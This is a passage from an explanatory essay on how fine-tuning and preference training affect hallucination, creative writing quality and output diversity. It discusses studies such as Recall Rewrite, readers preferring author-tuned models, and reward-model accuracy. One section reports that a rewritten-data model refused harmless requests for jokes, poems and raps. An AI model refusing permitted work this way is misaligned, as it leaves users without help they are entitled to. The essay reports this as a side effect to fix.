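In the first, Becker and colleagues kept the same filter and the same 3,165 rewritten answers but cut the refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7. Around 200 short refusals, about 6% of the training examples, therefore account for more than half of the improvement over standard SFT.

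The second experiment is the closest to a direct test of the knowledge-mismatch argument. The researchers built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers. The sets differed in which knowledge claims those other answers kept. One kept only known claims, one kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one kept only unknown claims. These are the results on biographies:

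| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that are true | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. A plausible reason is that refusals teach a model about its limits only if the other examples stay within those limits. The first set has answers where the model can recall the facts and refusals where it often can't, so its uncertainty helps predict which comes next. The third set also has confident answers full of information the model lacks, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to when to refuse.

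The fall in refusals from 214 to 4 is better evidence for learned guessing than anything in the experiments with single facts. Interference could make a model forget what it knew about a person, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce refusals.

Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship, but in this test, training on half unknown claims did about as much harm as training on all unknown claims. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last. Becker and colleagues ran this test on one base model and one dataset.

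### Side effects of rewriting

Recall Rewrite made the model more cautious where caution has no purpose. On an instruction-following benchmark, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, while the standard model refused none. Most of the refused prompts asked for jokes, poems, riddles or raps. The training data probably caused this, because GPT-5 mini had rewritten some harmless answers as refusals, including a reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases it wrote a refusal even though no claim had failed the test. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals in such cases.

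Apart from these refusals, the model followed instructions as well as the standard one. It also got better at recognizing made-up concepts, refusing 66% of the questions about them that it should have refused, up from 44%. But 71% of its refusals were correct, down from 79%.

Rewriting the demonstrations made the model guess less often, but its guesses were no more accurate than before. When asked about the Pokémon Glaceon, for example, it described wings that Glaceon doesn't have and made 15 false claims and 6 true ones.

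Developers can also leave the demonstrations as they are and change the loss. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) labels the factual parts of each answer and estimates how well supported they are. For poorly supported tokens, it adds a second loss that lowers the model's confidence, but only where the demonstrated token would remain its most likely prediction. The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 to 2.8 points over ordinary SFT, depending on the model. Those tests supply reference passages, so they mainly measure how closely a model sticks to a text, rather than whether it can detect when its memory is unreliable.

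No filter based on missing knowledge can catch every error, because models also misuse facts they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four companies a description that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. For many of the wrong choices, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

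### Training on scores instead

The guessing argument also implies that training on scores should reduce fabrication further, but OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT results seem to contradict this. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only a supplied text, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and the final InstructGPT model 21% of the time. The SFT-only model did so less often than the final one, as a reader of Goldberg's essay noted, so training on human preferences brought some of the fabrication back.

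This result is evidence against preference training as OpenAI did it then, but it is only weak evidence about whether SFT teaches guessing. The facts were in the prompt, and Goldberg had exempted that case from his argument. The result also fits Schulman's worry that human judges may reward a confident answer they can't check.

More recent figures look better for the later stages. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released it after each stage of training. They also fine-tuned the same base model themselves on the OpenAssistant data, with and without Recall Rewrite. False claims again follow from the published percentages:

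| OLMo 3 7B on biographies | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 34.7 |
| Then DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 66.3 |
| Then RL | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 72.4 |
| Standard SFT on OpenAssistant | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 | 35.2 |
| Recall Rewrite on OpenAssistant | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 56.6 |

The two later stages cut false claims by more than half without reducing the number of true ones. After RL, the model made about 1,100 more true claims than the Recall Rewrite model and only about 400 more false ones. On WildHalu, 83% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were true, against 79% after RL, but it again made fewer true claims in total.

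These figures can't show that RL is better than SFT at preventing fabrication, because the stages used different data and each started from the previous stage's model. Most of the drop came with DPO, not with RL. The RL stage used rewards that a program can verify, rather than a penalty for every false claim in a biography.

Scoring matters in tests as well as in RL. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, traces some errors to pre-training, before the model is trained on any demonstrations. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. The paper then argues that guessing persists because most tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by these tests favor ones that guess.

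In the relabelling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the scoring rule determines which model ranks higher. If only right answers count, the model that always answered scores 43 out of 100, and the one that learned to say "I don't know" scores 36. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first model scores −14 and the second about +14. A developer who counted only right answers would discard the more honest model. FActScore has the opposite fault, because it would favour a model that refuses every request.

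### Telling the two causes apart

To separate guessing from interference, an experiment has to include questions the model could never have answered. It also has to keep the demonstrations the same and vary only what the model knows before training on them.

Researchers could invent 10,000 towns with realistic names and assign each one a country. They would train one copy of a base model on ordinary documents about the towns, mixed with older text to prevent forgetting, until it could name each town's country. They would train a second copy on the same amount of text about something else. Both copies would then go through SFT on identical demonstrations, which give the countries of the 10,000 towns and answer "I don't know" for a few hundred other invented towns that appeared in neither copy's earlier training.

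Both copies then take two tests. The first covers cities that both could locate correctly just before SFT. The second covers a new set of invented towns that appear nowhere in the training data, so "I don't know" is the only good answer.

If SFT teaches guessing, the second copy should name countries for the new towns much more often than the first, because it was trained on confident answers about towns it had no information about, while the first was trained only on confident answers about familiar towns. If interference is the whole explanation, the two copies should guess about equally often, and the second should do worse only on familiar cities, because it has to store 10,000 new facts during SFT.

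If self-distillation restores the second copy's accuracy on familiar cities but the copy still makes up countries for the new towns, then guessing and interference are separate problems that need separate remedies. Researchers could also train the second copy with RL on the same questions, penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions. This would directly compare demonstrations rewritten to fit a model with scoring that lets the model learn by trial and error which questions it can answer.

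## Can imitation teach good creative writing?

If a model copies a skilled author closely enough, its prose should be about as good as the author's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the closest test of this so far, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a model on one author's books at a time. Readers preferred its excerpts to those by trained human writers imitating the same author. This is the strongest evidence that examples alone can teach good prose. But the excerpts were short, and other studies have found that a fine-tuned model's stories can become very similar to one another.

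### Thirty authors, one model each

The researchers chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (the MFA is the highest US degree in creative writing) and paid them to write excerpts of up to 450 words in an author's style. The instructions contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

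The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the events in each one. Each demonstration paired a description with its passage. They left out the passages that the human writers had been asked to recreate, and checked that the models' excerpts didn't repeat the books word for word.

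The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 members of the public with college degrees. They compared one AI excerpt with one human excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the excerpt closer to it.

The study reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio here compares the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt with the odds that the reader picks the human one. Since the reader must pick one of them, an AI excerpt that wins with probability p gives

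odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference. The squaring makes the ratios look more dramatic than the shares behind them, so a ratio of 8.16 means that readers picked the AI excerpt 74% of the time. In this table, the shares for the fine-tuned models are the study's own, and the shares for prompting follow from the formula:

| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: share picking AI | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: share picking AI |
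|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The experts' verdict is clear on style but much closer on quality, where the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, or a share of 52% to 63%. The conditions also differ in more than training, because the prompting results cover three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuning results cover one model and 30 authors.

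Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts generated from prompts with 20 sample excerpts, but only 3% of those generated after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to prefer excerpts that Pangram scored as less like AI text, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute about a sixth of this effect to clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant part of it.

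Fine-tuning on authors with more published pages didn't produce better models, which fits LIMA's finding that more examples from the same source made no difference. With all readers pooled, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. But general readers outnumbered experts seven to one, so this result mostly reflects general readers' taste.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI text came from prompting, but preferred the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. When giving their reasons, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, often saying that a text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

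The lay judges preferred AI writing even before fine-tuning, when experts strongly disliked it. A reward model trained on lay readers' choices would probably have given high scores to the prose the experts rejected.

### What copying one author leaves open

The study compared the model's writing with other people's imitations of the authors, not with the authors' own writing. It therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled imitator in a 450-word passage, but not that the model writes as well as Atwood.

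The examples also came from books that editors had worked on and publishers had accepted, by authors who had won major prizes. So although the SFT loss used no grades, the choice of authors relied on human judgements of quality. And the researchers started with GPT-4o, which had already been trained as an assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from undoing habits it learned in that earlier training.

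Each model learned a single voice, and its prompt described what happened in the scene. The model had to supply the words, rhythm and detail, but it didn't have to invent a plot or match its style to the request.

The readers judged literary fiction and creative non-fiction on style and quality, not truth. Adding details is part of writing a novel, and the training encouraged it because each passage contained details missing from its description. The same habit would produce fabrication in a biography, as expected from the guessing argument.

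The study also compared only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether a model would write much the same thing again.

### How much variety each stage removes

A model that writes bedtime stories is less useful if it gives every child the same one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training to find out when models lose variety. They compared three lines of models developed from the same base model. The Think line learned to reason at length before answering, the Instruct line learned to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line was trained with RL without first going through SFT or DPO.

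The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The table gives the average change over 15 kinds of task, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

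The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average. SFT therefore removed the most variety in both of the lines that used it. Earlier studies had placed the main loss at different stages, including DPO for story writing, and the data may explain the difference. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million answers by just two teacher models, and a model that imitates two others closely will have little more range than they do.

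The Instruct line gives some support to this explanation. Its SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, which had left 38% of the base model's diversity. This second round of SFT, on answers from a wider set of sources, raised the figure to 62%. The wider data may not be the only cause, because retraining a model that has lost so much diversity could also restore some of it.

Stories became much less varied after training. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains, from 1 for sixteen identical stories to 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. The base model scored 6.9 on story prompts, and both finished models scored about 2.6. Meanwhile, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied, so it was using different words to write similar stories. Some events still differed between stories, since a program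 that checks whether texts contradict each other continued to find contradictions.

Losing some of the variety did not make the stories worse, at least according to GPT-4.1 mini, which judged them in place of human readers. It chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

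Karouzos and colleagues separated useful variety from error on tasks with checkable answers by looking only at the correct answers. On one test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers, compared with 38% on one programming test. Stories have no correct answers, so this method doesn't work for them.

### Why judgements also narrow the range

In theory, preference training should narrow a model's range more than SFT does. Suppose 60% of readers prefer "hauled up" in the biologist's introduction and 40% prefer "pulled up". If writers split the same way, a model that imitates them perfectly will use both phrases in those proportions.

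*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows what happens when a model learns from such comparisons through DPO or RL with the usual penalty for drift. The weight on that penalty, β, is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If the two phrases start out equally likely, the ideal solution has

odds of "hauled up" = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a mild preference makes the model write "hauled up" 98% of the time. The same effect helps when judges dislike made-up quotations, because it makes those rare too. The formula doesn't distinguish a bad answer from a good one that slightly fewer people like. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about RL from human feedback, where the reward doesn't account for diversity and developers rely on the drift penalty to preserve some of it.

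The Olmo results don't contradict this. DPO reduced variety a lot in the Instruct line but very little in the Think line, where SFT had already removed most of it.

### Keeping alternatives alive during SFT

Besides widening the data, developers can change the loss. The self-distillation method that Kaplan and colleagues used against forgetting should also preserve variety, because it penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

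Take the earlier example of an introduction with three equally good wordings at each of ten places. Suppose the frozen copy gives every wording a probability of one third, and ordinary SFT raises the demonstrated ones to 0.9. With a penalty of equal weight to the SFT loss, the total is lowest when the demonstrated wording has a probability of two thirds and the others have one sixth each. If the model then writes two introductions, this is how often they will match:

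| Model | Average number of places, out of 10, with the same wording |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 3.3 |
| SFT with the penalty | 5.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 8.2 |

The penalty protects facts to which the frozen copy already gives a high probability. If the user has pasted in the record and the copy gives "thirty years" a probability of 0.98, training on "thirty years" raises this to 0.99. But the penalty preserves uncertainty about facts as well as variety in wording. If the copy gives Bergen a probability of only 0.4 as her birthplace, training on the correct answer raises this to 0.7 and leaves 0.3 on the wrong towns.

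The method's benefit for stories is only a prediction from the formula, since Kaplan and colleagues mainly tested recall of facts.

### SFT and RL on the same writing tasks

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison of training methods. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on writing tasks and tested it after each stage of training using WritingBench, a set of 1,000 requests. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the training answers.

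Most of their versions also used rubrics to choose the best of five candidate answers as the demonstration, to show the writing model the criteria in its prompt, and to provide the reward in RL. For new requests, another small model wrote the rubric.

The researchers made the rubrics in two ways. The simple way was to ask Qwen3-32B for a complete rubric at once. The other way took three steps, in which Qwen3-32B proposed 15 to 20 criteria, merged them into 5 to 8, and then described what each level of performance would look like. These are the results, with a separate column for literature and art:

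| Training | All requests | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-4B | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| SFT without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| SFT with simple rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| SFT with simple rubrics, then RL | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| SFT with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| SFT with three-step rubrics, then RL | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Plain SFT raised the overall score by 0.044, three-step rubrics added 0.091, and RL added another 0.047. Most of the improvement therefore came before RL, from imitating selected answers with the criteria stated explicitly. Simple rubrics didn't help SFT, so the quality of the criteria mattered a great deal.

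In literature and art, plain SFT improved results by only 0.02. RL added 0.07 after the three-step rubrics and 0.13 after the simple ones, which is more than it added overall. This fits the idea that creative quality is harder to learn from examples than the conventions of a business report.

The table doesn't show that RL is a better use of effort than more SFT. The RL stage used about 4,000 additional prompts, and no version of the model received further SFT on those prompts instead. The rubrics' three jobs also changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

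After SFT with three-step rubrics, the small model scored higher than Qwen3-32B, which had written its training examples and scored 0.788. Imitating the best of five answers can make a model better than the one that wrote them, because the selected answers are better than the writer model's average. But the small model also saw a rubric with each request, while Qwen3-32B was scored without one.

All the scores in the table come from a critic model trained for WritingBench. Four human experts also rated some of the finished models. They gave the original Qwen3-4B 0.546 and the fully trained version 0.708, which confirms the overall gain but doesn't show which stage produced it.

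### When the reward is only for good writing

Training on grades also has problems. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with several different rewards. One was a writing score from a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. Another checked whether an answer met every explicit requirement, such as a word limit. They measured writing quality on WritingBench, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, on a ten-point scale. They measured how well the models followed instructions on ComplexBench, which combines several requirements in each request, and IFEval, whose requirements a program can check.

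| Reward in RL | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Requirement check only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

For the second row, the paper's table gives a quality score of 7.05, but its text reports a rise from 6.14 to 6.35. Either way, the judge rated the model's writing as better, but the model followed instructions less well.

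RLMR, the combined method, lowers the score of any answer that breaks a requirement until it falls below the average for its group. Suppose three answers to a request score 8, 7 and 4 for writing, and the one that scored 8 exceeds the word limit. On the writing score alone, RL would reinforce that answer most. RLMR subtracts 4 points from it, which leaves scores of 4, 7 and 4 and an average of 5. Only the answer that scored 7 is above average, so RL makes that one more probable. Averaging the two rewards doesn't guarantee that an answer that breaks a requirement will fall below average, because a high writing score can outweigh the penalty.

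Human experts also compared outputs in pairs, and RLMR won 72.75% of the time. The experiment shows how to design a reward, but it can't show whether rewards beat imitation because it didn't include a version trained on more demonstrations. The requirements concerned things like length, format and content restrictions, and Liao and colleagues didn't test whether a check for unsupported claims would work as well against invented quotations.

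### Can judges recognize good writing?

Training on judgements can teach taste only if the judges have taste themselves. Reward models judge well when one answer contains an obvious mistake. To test them without such mistakes, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. They removed texts with bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and rejected pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the rest for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores were at least a point apart.

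Guessing would get 50% of these pairs right. The four standard reward models, which read a text and output a score, averaged 52.7%. Fourteen general language models acting as judges, including some of the strongest models of mid-2025, averaged 53.9%. The ones that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

Three reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose did better. The best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, got 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese pairs right. But *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. Combining the two languages can't explain this, since any average of the two scores would be above 73%. The paper's own judge, which writes a rubric first, scored 63.2%. So most automatic judges score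 between chance and the low sixties on this test, and it is unclear whether RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is far better.

The results on stories are more encouraging when the judge has been trained on stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected story comparisons from Reddit. The best general model they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human preferences 73% of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Ying and colleagues object that Reddit votes also reflect popularity and timing. Some of the reward models' accuracy may therefore come from predicting which stories get votes rather than judging their quality.

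Judges are much better at checking requirements than at judging taste. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, gave a model writing requests with several requirements and produced progressively worse answers by deleting more of the requirements before it wrote. They then asked reward models to rank the answers. Their own reward model scored 94.6 for agreement with the correct order, where 100 is perfect, and human annotators scored 95.7. This may partly explain why rubrics helped so much in Writer-R1, since a rubric turns some questions of taste into requirements.

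A judge that is right 60% of the time can still be useful if its mistakes are random. Over many comparisons the errors cancel out, and training moves slowly in the right direction. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, more training makes the writing worse. There are signs of such consistent mistakes on WritingPreferenceBench, where one reward model was right on only 21.7% of the English scripts, so it usually preferred the text that people liked less. Scripts are a small category, though, so the exact figure is uncertain.

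### Comparisons or rubrics from the same experts

Rubrics and pairwise comparisons don't recover human judgement equally well. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. A lawyer then either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. Every lawyer used both methods, but on different tasks.

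| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the intended order of quality, pooled by task (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Typical time for one judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Individual comparisons were often wrong, but pooling several lawyers' choices gave nearly the right order because their errors cancelled out, which does not always happen. The rubrics did badly partly because they were too coarse. Answers of different quality received the same score on about three quarters of the criteria.

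Some of the advantage may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, then asked for new judgements. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Taken at face value, that would reduce the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result. But a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more, and the researchers don't treat the whole effect as bias.

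Legal work also differs from fiction in that a lawyer can list many of the points an analysis should cover, whereas few people could write down in advance what would make a story surprising. So comparisons may have an even larger advantage for stories, but this study can't show that.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of these studies gives imitation and judgement the same chance. A fair test would start from a base model that has had no other training and use the same experts throughout. Researchers would give each method the same number of expert hours and the same set of story prompts. They would then train four versions:

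- one on stories that the experts write
- one on the best of several stories by the model, with the experts choosing
- one on a few of the experts' stories, followed by DPO on their comparisons
- one on the same few stories, followed by RL with a reward model trained on those comparisons

Different experts would judge the stories without knowing their source. They would read them both individually and in sets of ten per prompt, since a model that reuses one excellent plot could win every comparison between individual stories. Some sets should come from the original experts, to show how much variety good writers produce.

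The researchers would repeat the test with two, four and eight times as many expert hours. If the version trained on written stories starts behind but catches up, its problem was a shortage of examples. If it stays behind while the version trained on selected stories keeps pace with the two trained on comparisons, imitation works but depends on someone grading the examples. If only the versions trained on comparisons keep improving, then models learn something from rejected stories that they don't learn from good examples.

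## Can one model learn when to invent and when not to?

The readers who compared fine-tuned models with human writers judged only style and quality, so invention did not count against the models. The same user may ask an assistant for a bedtime story and a biography within minutes, and the assistant answers both with the same parameters. Some requests call for both creativity and accuracy. A retirement speech should be funny, but it must also be accurate because everyone in the room knows the person it describes.

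### OpenAI's written rule

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version requires factual claims about the world to be correct, except where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", as in creative writing or role play. In one sample conversation, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the approved reply gives an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI comments that this isn't lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

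OpenAI also asks the model to be creative and take some risks where appropriate, but not at the expense of truthfulness. The model should leave out details that it is unsure of and the answer doesn't need. These rules settle most of the marine biologist example. The short story can include both "at dawn" and the quotation, but the introduction should omit them, because "at dawn" is uncertain and inessential and the quotation is invented.

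The document also ranks answers to factual questions from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each answer is than the one before it. A small penalty for wrong answers fits the ranking as well as a large one, so the ranking doesn't determine how confident the model should be before it answers.

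Mixed requests require more judgement. In another sample conversation, a user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods. OpenAI counts a reply that merely restates the offer as a violation. The approved reply offers three drafts, one of which lists cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, although the user never said what the bakery sells. The user can correct a wrong guess before posting, but in a finished biography a guess like that could pass for a fact. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card to her husband, the approved reply asks about special memories before writing anything.

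The person who asks for a text may also not be the person who reads it. Suppose a colleague wants a comic anecdote for a speech at the biologist's retirement party. The colleague knows the anecdote is made up, but the guests may believe it. By default, OpenAI doesn't want the model to mislead third parties either, though explicit instructions can override this. The model still has to judge whether the anecdote is so absurd that nobody will mistake it for a memory.

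Publishing a rule doesn't make models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

### The claim that creativity costs accuracy

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no single configuration of a model can be best at both creative and factual writing, because the mechanisms that produce original text also produce false text. In their view, a model meant for everything will therefore be too cautious for fiction and too error-prone for facts.

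Their argument starts from *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token a raw score z, and a program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z′/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, these are the probabilities the model learned in training. Suppose the model gives "rowed" 80% and "swam" 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the odds to 16 to 1, and "swam" falls to 6%. Raising T to 2 changes them to 2 to 1, and "swam" rises to 33%. Higher temperatures make text more varied, but they also make the model choose unlikely tokens more often, and some of those tokens make the text false.

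A model might spread its probability over many tokens for two reasons. It may not know the answer, as with an obscure birthplace, or there may be many good answers, as with the first line of a story. A high temperature is harmful in the first case but useful in the second. Mohsin and colleagues argue that models have no explicit mechanism for telling the two apart, so one fixed temperature has to serve both.

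They then write the trade-off as an equation:

A + αC = κ

A measures accuracy, C measures creativity, α is the weight on creativity, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, creativity can increase only if accuracy decreases.

The equation assumes a trade-off that Mohsin and colleagues don't derive from anything about how models work. They propose the fixed total as a natural framework. Suppose a model has a level of inventiveness s between 0 and 1, and it scores 1 − s for accuracy on biographies and s for creativity on stories. The total is fixed if s is the same for every request, because the two scores then always add up to 1. But if the model can set s to 0 for biographies and to 1 for stories, they add up to 2.

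The argument depends on the claim that models can't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but there is evidence against a strong version of that claim. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know", it withheld far more wrong answers than right ones, so it must have had some usable information about what it didn't know.

A model can write new sentences without making new claims. Mohsin and colleagues also discuss the idea that improvisation requires hallucination, since a model that could only repeat its training data would never write anything new. But the vivid and true introduction to the biologist is very unlikely to appear word for word in any training data, even though everything in it comes from the record. A short story does need made-up events, but inventing them isn't fabrication.

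Mohsin and colleagues cite earlier work on temperature as evidence and report no measurements of their own. They also state, without figures, that models tuned for factual accuracy do worse at predicting creative text and that models tuned for storytelling make more factual errors. That could happen because developers trained each model for only one job, so it doesn't show what happens to a model trained for both.

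### Three ways to reduce hallucination, and their effect on creativity

If the trade-off were general, any method that reduces hallucination should also reduce creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected to find this when they tested three such methods:

- *Chain of Verification* (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
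- *Decoding by Contrasting Layers* (DoLa) uses the fact that a model processes text in a stack of layers. It takes a provisional prediction from an early layer and subtracts its scores from those of the last layer, which favours tokens that gained support along the way.
- *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers borrowed a distinction from psychology between *convergent thinking*, which means solving a problem correctly within its limits, and *divergent thinking*, which means coming up with different ideas. They measured both on two benchmarks:

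| | NeoCoder (programming) | CS4 (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 199 problems, with up to five programming techniques forbidden | 50 story ideas, each with 7 to 39 requirements |
| Convergent score | Share of programs that work and avoid the forbidden techniques | Coherence multiplied by the share of requirements met |
| Divergent score | Share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions | Shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct, multiplied together |

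They used models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Convergent scores hardly moved. Divergent scores changed as follows, compared with the same model without the method:

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for the smallest LLaMA; +2% to +4% for LLaMA 8B and the Qwen model; −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for two LLaMA models; about +2% for Mistral |
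| DoLa | Mostly −0.5% to −2.5% | About −8% for the smallest LLaMA; −2% to −3% for the other two |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions make a model reconsider its first idea and explore others. They didn't test which part of the procedure caused the gain, so it could also come from just writing a second draft.

To examine DoLa more closely, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activity in each layer, whether a model was about to write an unusual program. The classifiers did better with early layers than with late ones, and DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions. They then strengthened the five layers most linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked to it. Divergent scores rose on both benchmarks and convergent scores didn't fall, which supports the researchers' explanation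 of DoLa's effect. The neutral result for RAG is less informative, because the retrieved documents were coding tutorials and the problems were written as short stories, so they were often a poor match.

These results suggest that methods for reducing hallucination can affect creativity differently. But Banerjee and colleagues didn't report how often the models hallucinated, so it's unclear whether CoVe made the same answers both more varied and more accurate. The divergent scores are also narrow, since a program gets credit for an unusual technique even if it fails, and a story gets credit for not repeating phrases even if its plot is stale.

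All three methods work while the model is answering and don't change its parameters. The experiment therefore also can't show whether SFT on demonstrations could teach a model to be inventive in a story and careful in a biography.

### Temperature after human feedback

*Llama 2* compares how varied a model's answers are at different stages of training. Meta's researchers sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They measured how much the answers to the same prompt overlapped for the SFT model and for successive versions trained with RL on human feedback.

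Raising the temperature still made the RL models' answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, more varied, much as it did for the SFT model. But as RL training went on, it had less and less effect on their answers to factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, as though the models had learned to lower their own temperature for facts.

The ideal solution for RL with a drift penalty suggests how one model can learn when to invent and when not to, since it changes the odds between two answers only if their rewards differ. Suppose the SFT model names the right capital 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, the odds fall to about 4 to 1, and the model is right 81% of the time. If judges' preference for the right answer multiplies the original odds by 100, they become 900 to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, they are still about 93 to 1, and the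 model is right about 99% of the time. If judges like two openings for a poem equally well, training doesn't change the odds between them, and temperature affects those odds as before.

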